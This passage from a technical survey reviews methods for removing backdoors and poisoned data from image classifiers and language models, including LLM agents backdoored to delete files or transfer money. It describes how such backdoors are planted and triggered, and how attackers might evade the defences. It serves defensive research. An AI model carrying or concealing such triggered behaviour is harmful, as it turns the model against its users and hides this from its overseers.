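Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses an objective that compares the probability the current model gives to an unwanted answer with the probability the original model gave it. Its updates against the answer weaken as the current model becomes less likely to produce it, whereas plain gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes NPO as more stable than gradient ascent and better at preserving the model's usefulness, but still treats retraining without the poison as the gold standard.

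*Position* (2026) argues that researchers apply the term "unlearning" too loosely to language models. It cites Pawelczyk and colleagues' results as evidence that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour. It describes poisoning as a useful test because the attacker aims to change the model's behaviour, not to make it memorise a text, so a method that only stops the model from repeating certain sentences would fail.

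The language model in those results had 355 million parameters, while 250 documents could poison models with up to 13 billion. Larger models might be harder or easier to repair, and the GPT-2 results don't show which. Suitable examples did, however, remove the German backdoor from a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A defender who holds all the poison could produce such examples by keeping each poisoned input and replacing the attacker's answer with the correct one. This would not work for clean-label poison, where the answers are already correct.

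## Unlearning when only part of the poison is known

A developer who has found some poison usually can't tell how much is left. Goel and colleagues assume that the developer finds a random sample of the poison by carefully inspecting a random part of the training set. Corrective unlearning then has to remove the effect of all the poison, using this sample, the trained model and a training set that still contains the rest of the poison.

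Their main measure is corrected accuracy, the share of affected inputs to which the model gives the true label. For a backdoor, the affected inputs are unseen pictures with the trigger. This is a stricter test than the attack success rate. If a model used to assign a cat picture with the trigger to class zero and now labels it a truck, the attack has failed, but the label is still wrong. They also measure accuracy on all other test inputs to see how much the repair reduced it.

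### Why retraining learns the attack again

The mail filter scores each email as *ua* + *vt*, where *a* marks an advertisement and *t* marks the trigger "zephyr", and the attacker's ten emails push *v* to −1. If the defender finds four of them and retrains without those, *v* ends at −1 again, because clean advertisements keep *u* at 1 and the other six poisoned emails still require *u* + *v* = 0. A single undiscovered email would have the same effect if training went on long enough. Fewer poisoned emails only make *v* move more slowly, so a short run might end before the backdoor forms.

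Goel and colleagues tested this with their white-speck version of the *BadNets* attack. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, in steps of 10%. Retraining did not improve corrected accuracy until they had identified about 80% of the poison, which left 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the data. When they had identified all the poison, retraining did better than any other method. Trends were similar when they poisoned 0.2% or 2% of the data.

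SCRUB and further training on the retain set also did poorly. Both train on *R*, which still contains the undiscovered poison, so they keep reinforcing the backdoor.

A second test used only wrong labels. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, altering 10% of the dataset, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100, altering 1%. A labelling contractor could introduce such errors maliciously or because of confusing instructions. Retraining improved steadily as the identified fraction of wrong labels rose, probably because correctly labelled images counteract mislabelled ones, whereas nothing in the clean data counteracts a trigger in this way. Removing half of the mislabelled cats raises the share of cat pictures with the right label from a half to two-thirds.

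When the forget set is incomplete, the defender has to infer from a few poisoned examples what the rest do. The defender could train a detector on the poison already found and use it to look for more. Goel and colleagues warn that results in learning theory suggest this may be impossible when the examples are few, the data has many dimensions and the alteration is subtle. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and their defender has at most 500 poisoned examples.

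### Shrinking the parameters that carry the trigger

One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), worked when only 10% of the poison was known. Foster and colleagues proposed it in 2023. SSD does no further training, so it can't relearn the attack from the retain set. It finds parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data in general, and moves them towards zero.

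The importance of a parameter θᵢ to a set of examples *S* is the average squared gradient,

*I*_S = average over *S* of (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)².

The method computes this for the forget set *F* and for the whole training set *D*. If *I*_F > *c* *I*_D, where *c* is a threshold, it replaces θᵢ by βθᵢ, with

β = min(λ *I*_D / *I*_F, 1).

Otherwise it leaves the parameter alone. A lower *c* means that more parameters shrink, and a lower λ means that they shrink further.

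Suppose that half of the mail filter's 1,000 training emails are advertisements, and that every email that uses a parameter adds the same amount to its importance. All four emails in the forget set use *v*, but only ten of the 1,000 training emails do, so *v* is 100 times as important to the forget set as to the training set. The parameter *u* is only twice as important, because half of all emails use it. With *c* = 10 and λ = 1, *u* stays at 1 and *v* shrinks from −1 to −0.01. An advertisement containing "zephyr" now scores 0.99, and the filter blocks it. Because importance is an average, finding one poisoned email would give the defender the same result as finding four. The six undiscovered emails do little to stop *v* from shrinking, because they are a tiny part of the training set.

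In Goel and colleagues' experiments, dampening restored corrected accuracy on the backdoor even with only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified. It took less than two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10, from 90.52%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. On the swapped classes, it did no better than the unrepaired model, whatever fraction of the poisoned images was identified.

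To find out why, they compared the importance ratios *I*_F / *I*_D in the two cases. With the backdoor, a few parameters had extreme ratios, up to about 800. With the swapped classes, there were no such outliers, and all ratios were below 200. This fits the idea that a trigger depends on a few parameters, which the method can shrink, whereas the distinction between cats and dogs depends on many parameters that the model also needs for other things. The evidence is indirect, because they did not test whether shrinking only the outliers would remove the backdoor. But other researchers had already removed backdoors by deleting a small number of parameters.

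These results also depended on tuning. For each fraction of the poison identified, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the best. They scored each combination by the model's accuracy on validation images and by how many of the identified poisoned images received a new label. Other settings often failed to remove the backdoor.

SCRUB did much better on a medical dataset in which the model only has to decide whether a tissue scan shows cancer. SCRUB pushes the model away from its old answers, which corrects a poisoned answer when there are only two classes, but with ten classes the model can move to any of the other nine.

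### Limiting the damage

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) kept the principle of dampening but changed how to estimate importance and decide when to stop.

Their first change deals with errors in the ratio. If noise gives a parameter almost no importance to the training set, the ratio *I*_F / *I*_D becomes huge, and the method may shrink a parameter that the model needs. They therefore measure importance by how strongly a parameter affects the length of the model's output vector *f*(*x*; θ):

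Ωᵢ = average over *S* of |∂‖*f*(*x*; θ)‖ / ∂θᵢ|.

An earlier method used the square of the length. Squaring widens the gap between large and small values, so using the unsquared length produces fewer extreme ratios.

The other change is a new stopping rule, which uses the identified poison instead of the usual check for a fall in accuracy on the training data. That accuracy is misleading here because undiscovered poisoned images carry the attacker's label, so it drops when the repaired model stops predicting that label for them. Potion starts with a few parameters and gradually includes more, until the share of identified images that receive the attacker's label falls to a fifth of its original value. The target is above zero because the attacker put the trigger on random images, and in a ten-class dataset about a tenth of them really belong to the attacker's class. Reducing the share further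 would introduce errors into the model.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup used Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. The table gives averages over both datasets, all three amounts of poison, and cases where the defender has identified from 10% to 100% of the poison. "Healed" means corrected accuracy as a percentage of what retraining without any of the poison achieves. The last column is for a defender who has found only one poisoned image.

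| Method | Healed | Accuracy lost, in points | Healed, one image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 | 68.01% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.41% | 5.68 | 18.24% |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | none | 19.49% |
| No repair | 18.24% | none | 18.24% |

The average for retraining overstates how well it usually worked, because it includes the cases where the defender had found all the poison. Using the new stopping rule with the original importance estimate healed 87.52% of the poison and lowered accuracy by 3.76 points, so the rule accounts for a little under half of Potion's improvement. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

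The researchers also tested other triggers on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, trained on Imagenette. Potion healed 97.28% of the damage from a fixed patch and 97.67% from a patch in a random corner, though the second result is less impressive because the unrepaired model already scored 56.33%. A faint wave pattern over the whole image was harder to remove. Potion healed 80.78% of that damage, against 26.15% for retraining. The researchers suspect that a trigger blended into the picture is harder to separate from the rest of the model. When given only one poisoned image, Potion failed to remove the random-corner patch and did little against the waves.

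None of these tests used poison designed to resist dampening. An attacker who knew the method could try to spread the trigger's effect over many parameters, and the wave pattern gives some reason to think this might work. Clean-label attacks such as Witches' Brew would also cause problems for the stopping rule, since the search could reach its target only by making the model misclassify correctly labelled examples.

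### Diverting the poison into spare neurons

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup left out swapped labels, arguing that a network memorises each mislabelled image separately, so there is no common pattern to remove. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, looked for a method to handle both kinds of corruption. They describe corrupted data by how much of it the defender has found and by its regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Images with random wrong labels have almost nothing in common, those from two swapped classes have more, and those with the same trigger and label have the most.

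The regularity of the poison helps explain when retraining fails. The model learns a rule from a few undiscovered images with a trigger and applies it to every input with that trigger, whereas an undiscovered image with a random wrong label mostly affects the model's answer for that image. Dampening works less well on irregular errors, because it relies on the corruption depending on a few parameters, and irregular errors are probably scattered over many.

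REM accepts that training on the retain set will bring the corruption back, but tries to control where in the network it ends up. It has four steps:

1. Add new neurons with random parameters to the trained network.
2. Unlearn the identified examples from the original part with negative preference optimisation, without using the retain set. This lowers accuracy.
3. Restore accuracy by training on the full dataset, including the identified poison. Every example passes through the whole original part and through a selection of the new neurons. The identified examples all share one selection, while each of the others gets a random one. Meanwhile, the unlearning of the identified examples from the original part continues.
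4. Delete the new neurons.

In the third step, the network can most easily fit the attacker's labels through the new neurons that the identified examples share. It doesn't need these neurons to fit the clean data, because the original part still holds most of what the model learned from that data. An undiscovered poisoned image uses some of the same new neurons by chance, so the trigger can act through them instead of re-entering the original part. The overlap is only partial, which the researchers regard as a limitation. A version that used the full set of corrupted images when assigning neurons did slightly better.

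They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images by assigning random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes or adding a trigger, and identified between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images. The table gives averages over all three corruptions. The middle column is the share of corrupted training images that the model labels correctly after the repair, so it isn't comparable with the "healed" figures for Potion above.

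| Method | Corrupted images labelled correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% |
| SCRUB | 47.09% | 90.71% |
| No repair | 35.33% | 89.94% |

Potion did very well on the trigger and badly on the other two corruptions, where its search probably kept shrinking parameters to reach its target until it ruined the model. The average across the three corruptions therefore matters most to a defender who doesn't know which kind to expect. A defender who has seen a patch on every identified image has good reason to choose Potion.

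Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues also tracked one repair of the trigger attack after identifying half of the poison. Over five rounds of training, the share of poisoned images given the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The network still gave the attacker's label when the new neurons were switched on, so the backdoor had apparently moved into them. REM also performed best on a vision transformer trained on house numbers, though by a smaller margin. The three corruptions were fixed in advance, so these results don't show how well REM would work against an attacker who knew about the redirection.

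### Resetting parameters and training again

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD as a privacy method. A company that must delete someone's data at once may no longer have that data (the forget set) when it starts unlearning. With RELOAD, the developer saves the summed gradient *g*_D for the full dataset at the end of training. Later, the developer computes *g*_R for the retain set and subtracts it to recover the gradient for the deleted examples, *g*_F = *g*_D − *g*_R.

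RELOAD takes one ascent step along *g*_F. For each parameter, it then computes

(|*g*_F| + ε) / (|*g*_D| + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It gives the parameters with the lowest values new random starting values and trains the model on the retain set until it converges. Newatia and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the parameter already fits the forget set closely. Dampening, by contrast, picks parameters with high ratios. The two rules are less contradictory than they seem, because dampening squares each example's gradient before averaging, whereas RELOAD adds the gradients first, so opposing ones cancel.

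The corrective unlearning experiments with RELOAD followed Goel and colleagues' tests. With 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy whenever at least 10% of the poisoned images were identified, while the other methods often performed poorly when few were. The attacks were standard ones that did not adapt to the defence.

The result is surprising because only ten of the 100 poisoned images were identified. The other 90 are still in the data that RELOAD trains on to convergence, and Goel and colleagues found that such training maintains a backdoor. Perhaps 90 images are too few to rebuild the backdoor from the reset parameters, although 100 were enough to create it. A test with more poison would help to settle this. On CIFAR-100, BadT removed poison better than RELOAD but needed much more computation, whereas Goel and colleagues had found that BadT performed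 poorly on both datasets. Differences like this suggest that the rankings depend heavily on settings and the amount of poison.

### When the found poison doesn't represent the rest

All these tests gave the defender a random sample of the poison, but getting one is laborious. To find 10% of the poison by random inspection, a developer has to inspect about 10% of the training set. If there are 250 poisoned documents in a million, carefully reading 10,000 would turn up two or three on average. Most developers would instead use an automatic detector, which finds the poison it scores as most suspicious rather than a random sample.

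*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* poisons the data used to fine-tune nine language models for text summarisation, so that their summaries reverse a document's sentiment, insert toxic language, change facts or add demographic bias. None of these attacks needs a trigger. Between 2.5% and 50% of the data was poisoned, and the defender knew none of the poison in advance. The defence measures each training example's influence on the model's summaries of about 1,000 clean documents and selects the most influential examples. It then checks these for signs of poisoning, such as a gloomy summary of a cheerful text, and applies gradient ascent to those it flags.

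Of the examples the detector flagged, 85–92% were poisoned. This precision doesn't measure α, since the detector may have missed most of the poison. Unlearning restored 85.3% of the models' original behaviour on average. For instance, the poison had made the models copy more sentences instead of rephrasing them, and unlearning reversed most of this change.

Unlike the image studies, this one included attackers who knew about the defence. They tried poison with only moderate influence, mixtures of two aims, poison designed to hide its effect on the gradients, and poison spread across training batches. Recovery fell only modestly, to 78–82%, but this result may not carry over to backdoors. A summarisation model also learns from many clean summaries, which compete with any poison the defender misses. This is closer to the case of the swapped cats and dogs, where finding each piece of poison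 brings some improvement.

If the known poison is a biased sample, unlearning can leave an entire backdoor in place. Suppose the mail filter's attacker also uses a second trigger, "quartz", with its own parameter *w* = −1, and the detector finds only emails containing "zephyr". None of the found emails uses *w*, so its importance to the forget set is zero and dampening leaves it at −1. Potion's search would still stop, because the filter now handles the found emails correctly. An attacker could arrange this deliberately by planting conspicuous poison as a decoy. Goel and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to the unlearning method to future work.

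Detectors also flag clean examples, but Goel and colleagues assumed in their tests that this never happens. If the mail filter's forget set contains 36 clean advertisements as well as the four poisoned ones, only a tenth of the set uses *v*, and *v*'s importance ratio falls from 100 to 10. With *c* = 10, the ratio no longer exceeds the threshold, so the backdoor remains.

False positives could be worse for Potion. In a test with a *BadNets* patch in CIFAR-10, only 17.6% of the images that Δ-Influence flagged were poisoned. If Potion used those images as its forget set, removing the backdoor would change the predicted labels of fewer than a fifth of them. Potion's search would therefore continue until the model also misclassified most of the clean images in the set.

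A defender can avoid this by having people check the list and keep only clear cases. Potion's results with a single image suggest that a few confirmed examples may be enough against a simple patch. But people are likely to confirm only the conspicuous examples, which makes the sample even less representative of any subtler poison in the same dataset.

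## Removing a backdoor through its trigger

A company that downloads a model usually doesn't have the training data, so it can't search the data for poison. It can still remove a backdoor if it knows the trigger, or something that has the same effect. To do so, it adds the trigger to clean examples, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them.

The mail filter that scores each email as *ua* + *vt* shows why this works. The attack left *v* at −1, and training on clean email can't change it. If the defender inserts the trigger "zephyr" into ordinary emails, an advertisement with the word scores 0 when it should score 1, and a legitimate email with the word scores −1 when it should score 0. Both errors cause training to raise *v* until it reaches 0, and the filter then ignores the word.

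The defender can remove a backdoor this way without any poisoned examples, but has to find the trigger. The method works only against backdoors, because targeted poisoning attacks such as Witches' Brew have no trigger to train against.

### Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

A defender can sometimes recover the trigger from the model itself. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean model label every picture "speed limit" would require changing a large part of each picture, whereas in a backdoored model it is enough to change the few pixels of the trigger.

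The defender needs the model's parameters and some correctly labelled pictures. For each label *y*, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to nearly every picture. The patch consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask *m*, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask determines how far the pattern replaces the original picture *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ.

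The program keeps the model's parameters fixed and chooses *m* and Δ to minimise

average over clean pictures of ℓ(θ; *x*′, *y*) + λ|*m*|,

where |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values and measures the size of the patch. The first term makes the patch effective, and the second keeps it small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of the pictures.

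An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. The test scores each patch by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. A small patch that scores above 2 is suspicious. Suppose the patches for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 80 and the median distance from it is 15, so the smallest patch scores 68 / (1.4826 × 15), or about 3.1. The next smallest scores about 0.9.

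In tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. Some individual labels were falsely flagged, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face-recognition model. In the four models with *BadNets* backdoors, the reconstructed patch appeared in the same corner as the attacker's white square but was smaller.

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Wang and colleagues then took a tenth of the clean training pictures, or all of them for the smaller face dataset, and added the reconstructed patch to a fifth of this sample without changing the labels. They trained each model on this set for one pass. For comparison, they trained the models on clean pictures alone. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger worked.

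| Model | Before | After training with the patch | After training on clean pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Faces, "Trojan Square" | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, for the traffic-sign model. Training on clean pictures alone lowered its clean accuracy by 4.5 points, so the patch probably did not cause the loss.

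Trojan Square is a backdoor that other researchers had inserted into an already trained model, using a trigger designed to activate particular neurons. The reconstructed patch was less than a tenth of the original trigger's size and lay in a different part of the image. Training against it still worked, presumably because it set off the same backdoor.

Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the neurons that responded most strongly to the patch. On Trojan Square, deleting 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the patch would have believed the backdoor was nearly gone.

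### Triggers that defeat reconstruction

Large triggers escape detection because the patch for the attacked label is no longer unusually small. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures of traffic signs, the test failed once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. People would notice a square that size. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture, such as the frequency trigger used to test Δ-Influence, is harder to see, and a search for small patches is poorly suited to finding it.

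An attacker can also plant backdoors for many labels, so that small patches are no longer unusual. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels were attacked, the test could not reliably identify them. The search still reconstructed the triggers, and when all 43 labels had backdoors, training against all 43 patches reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A cautious defender can therefore skip the test and train against every patch.

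If several triggers lead to the same label, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions and needed three rounds of searching and training to bring the success rate of every trigger below 5%.

A trigger that works only on some classes is harder to find. If a sticker turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs, a search for a patch that works on every picture will miss it. The defender has to search each pair of source and target labels separately, so 43 labels require 1,806 searches. Even the ordinary search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 faces on one graphics processor, though stopping unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

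### Searching and repairing together

Instead of reconstructing a trigger for each label and then repairing the model, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the two steps in one optimisation problem:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ *C* of *H*(δ, θ),

where *H*(δ, θ) is the average of ℓ(θ; *x* + δ, *y*) over the clean pictures. The inner part looks for the single pattern δ, no larger than *C*, that raises the error most when added to every picture. The outer part changes the parameters so that even this pattern does little harm. The inner search only has to make the correct answers wrong, so the defender needn't guess which label the attacker chose, or how many.

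The obvious procedure is to alternate, finding the worst pattern for the current model and then training the model against it. When Zeng and colleagues ran a simple version of this 20 times, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. One reason is that the search never finds exactly the worst pattern. Another is that every change to the model also changes which pattern is worst. They therefore used a gradient with two terms:

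∂*H*/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂*H*/∂δ.

The first term treats the pattern as fixed. The second accounts for how the pattern would change when the parameters change. Computing ∂δ/∂θ requires an inverse Hessian, as influence functions do, but this Hessian describes how the error curves as the pattern changes. Here too, an iterative approximation avoids computing the inverse explicitly.

The method usually did better than the best of six other defences. With one attacked label, it was more than 13 times as fast as the fastest of them. It still worked with only 100 clean pictures, when the other six all failed. The training covers only patterns smaller than *C*, but Zeng and colleagues found that a large *C* had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy.

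### Finding a trigger in text

Searches for a trigger in an image model change pixels a little at a time. Searching text is harder because words can't change gradually, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word phrases. A language model that writes freely also has no short list of labels to search. Developers can't rely on standard safety training instead, because it has failed to remove some backdoors.

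*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* presents a method for text classifiers that estimates the trigger from the training data. A clustering program flags texts that are likely to be poisoned, and the method treats any words, phrases or sentence structure they share as the trigger. It still relies on finding some poisoned examples, but uses them only to learn what the trigger looks like.

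The method is designed to avoid trigger shifting, a problem with gradient ascent. Lowering the probability of the attacker's label raises the probabilities of all the others, so the trigger may lead to a different wrong label.

The new method trains on pairs consisting of a clean text *x* and the same text with the trigger, *x*ᵗ. It minimises

*L*_clean + *L*_pred + 0.1 *L*_rep + 0.05 ‖θ − θ₀‖².

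Here *L*_clean is the ordinary error on clean texts, and *L*_pred measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between *x* and *x*ᵗ. *L*_rep measures how much its internal representations of the two texts differ, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their starting values θ₀. If the output probabilities match exactly, the trigger has no effect on the answer, so it can't favour another label either.

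To detect trigger shifting, the researchers inserted the trigger into all test texts and compared the model's accuracy with that of a model trained without poison. They tested 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 30 of them, their method came closer to the clean model's accuracy than the strongest competing method did.

Triggers based on sentence structure remained difficult to remove. Mistral's accuracy on news stories stayed 31.7 points below the clean model's. On film reviews, the new method brought Llama 2's accuracy within 0.36 points of the clean model's, compared with 12.10 points for negative preference optimisation. But after the new method, Llama 2 still labelled about 20% of negative reviews containing the trigger as positive, compared with 6% after negative preference optimisation.

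Other defences for language models use a second model instead of the trigger. As the suspect model generates text, *CleanGen* (2024) checks whether it gives a word a much higher probability than the second model does, and if so, replaces it with a word from the second model. This blocks the attacker's text but leaves the backdoor in the parameters. *Lethe* (2025) changes the parameters by merging the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset. *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find what backdoors have in common, then suppresses the matching parts of the suspect model.

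The second model must not contain the same backdoor, which may be hard for a defender to guarantee. The method in Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026) is meant to remove this requirement. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues write in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) that the method still needs a lot of computation.

### Removing one backdoor can remove others

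Bouger and colleagues investigated whether training a model to ignore one known trigger also weakens backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. They used six language models from three families: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Gaperon with 1 and 8 billion. Each model had eight backdoors, in four pairs:

- The model switches to French or to German.
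- It describes something positive or something negative.
- It writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- It writes only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing each model's pretraining for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the examples. Gaperon's developers had already planted the French and German backdoors during its original pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six to that model.

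The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 further training steps. They inserted its trigger into 1% of the texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to continue the text normally after the trigger. In a control run, they trained the model on the same kind of text without any triggers. After each run, they added every trigger in turn to 1,000 new texts and checked what the model wrote next.

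In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the French backdoor also suppressed the letter-case ones. The control run left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting can't explain these effects.

The two fixed sentences were an exception in all six models. In the larger Llama model, they still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other kinds of backdoor. But removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but did not test this.

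In the larger Gaperon model, removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and vice versa. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another from an earlier stage of training, which matters to a developer who suspects that the pretraining data was poisoned. An earlier study of Gaperon may explain why the French and German backdoors are linked. It found that the language triggers mostly activated parts of the network that already controlled which language the model writes in.

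The removals did little damage to general ability. Scores on three standard tests stayed within about two points of the control run's, and were usually much closer. The earlier 50 steps did more damage to some models. The smaller Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.3 to 54.0. Bouger and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra pretraining, not to the backdoors.

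Transfer was greater when the trigger appeared in a larger share of the texts or the learning rate was higher. It may also depend on the form of the triggers. All eight were three odd words in the middle of ordinary text, and the model may partly have learned to ignore anything like that. To test this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. Bouger and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to their choice of backdoors, but they tested only one pair, which is too few to be sure.

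### Comparing the changes inside the model

To explain the transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals changed the model's internal activity. A language model consists of many components, and each one outputs a list of numbers, its activation, as it processes a text. To study, for example, why removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, the researchers gave the model texts ending with the French trigger. They measured how much the removal changed each component's activation and averaged the change over the texts. They call this average the component's shift.

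They did this once for the removal of the French backdoor itself, which gave the shifts *d*_French, and once for the removal of the German one, which gave *d*_German. They then added up the differences between the two:

distance = Σ_ℓ |*d*_German(ℓ) − *d*_French(ℓ)|.

Suppose a model has three components and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If another removal shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its distance from the first is 0.2. A removal that shifts them by 0, 0 and 0.3 has a distance of 0.8, so it should have less effect on the French backdoor.

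Less of the backdoor remained at smaller distances. The rank correlation between distance and attack success rate was about 0.88 to 0.95 for the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 for Gaperon. The relationship also looked like a threshold, because during a removal the other backdoor kept working until the distance had fallen far enough and then stopped quite suddenly. For the fixed sentence about Bob, no other kind of removal got close enough.

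This supports the idea that transfer happens when two removals change the same parts of the model, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. A model that stops responding to a trigger must process that trigger differently, so some correlation is expected however the transfer works. The measure also records only how much each component changed, and two removals could change a component by the same amount in different ways.

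A defender can't use the distance to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because computing the distance requires texts containing the backdoor's trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

### Installing a decoy and removing it

A defender who knows no trigger might still be able to use transfer. They would plant a decoy backdoor and then remove it, hoping that any hidden backdoor will go too. Bouger and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested it on agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

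The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and tested it on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The harmful actions included deleting a folder, changing a password and transferring money. In each experiment, they planted an original backdoor and then a decoy with a different trigger and action. The decoys' actions were harmful too, so a defender using this method would have to keep the model out of use until the decoy was removed.

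The decoy failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor in the other 100 before the decoy was removed.

| Original backdoor after the decoy was installed | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, original action gone | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In eight of the 19 cases in the second row, the original trigger set off the decoy's action at least half the time. For example, a request in French that used to make the agent delete files might now make it transfer money. This happened more often when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two locations, but the original action never persisted in such pairs.

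That pattern may come from the way Huang and colleagues built their backdoors. Their training examples taught the model to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before acting, and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. The researchers think the decoy overwrote the link between the phrase and the original action. A real attacker and a defender would be unlikely to choose the same phrase.

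Next they unlearned the decoy by training the model to behave well when the decoy's trigger was present. In 22 runs, the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of them. In another 18 runs, the model learned to announce that it had recognised the trigger and then decline the harmful action, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 14 of them. Many of the original backdoors in these runs had already stopped working when the decoy was added, so the figures probably overstate the effect of unlearning, but the unlearning step did eliminate almost all the backdoors that had survived the decoy.

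The model could stop acting on a trigger and still recognise it. After learning to announce and decline, it still recognised the decoy's trigger every time. In one repaired model, the researchers estimated which words each internal layer was steering the output towards. Traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers, although the agent behaved normally.

Attackers can make the procedure less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, installing a decoy erased only 28 of 78, or about 36%. Unlearning the decoy was again more effective, and left the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, which removed 52 of the 60 others. Unlearning the internet-address backdoor had the least effect on the rest. After one such run, a backdoor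 that transferred money in response to French still worked every time.

Planting a decoy can also damage the model. The unmodified Qwen3 completed between 50% and 69% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the type of task. Unlearning the decoy usually changed this by a few percentage points. But at the learning rate used for most of the experiments, the model completed at most 4% of the tasks after training with two of the combinations of trigger and action. A defender would notice such a failure and could try another decoy.

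### How realistic the test backdoors are

Both groups planted the backdoors that they later removed, and used far more poison than an attacker would probably manage. The poisoned examples for Bouger and colleagues' eight backdoors made up about 8% of the training data, and Huang and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in equal numbers. When a model is pretrained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Nobody has shown that a backdoor learned from so few examples responds to a decoy in the same way. Gaperon's language backdoors are closer to a real attack because the model learned them during its original pretraining, though its developers planted them for research.

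Real attackers may also choose different triggers, such as an everyday name like "Disney" or a whole kind of task. Training a model to ignore three odd words might do little against these. Huang and colleagues' triggers are more natural, since many users write in French or connect from a particular place, but they tested only one model and one set of simulated tasks.

An attacker who wants a model to insert a particular link or command needs it to produce an exact string of text. Among Bouger and colleagues' backdoors, those that produce fixed sentences most resemble this, and they largely survived the removal of other kinds. Removal transferred better for backdoors that change the language or letter case, but these are less useful to an attacker.

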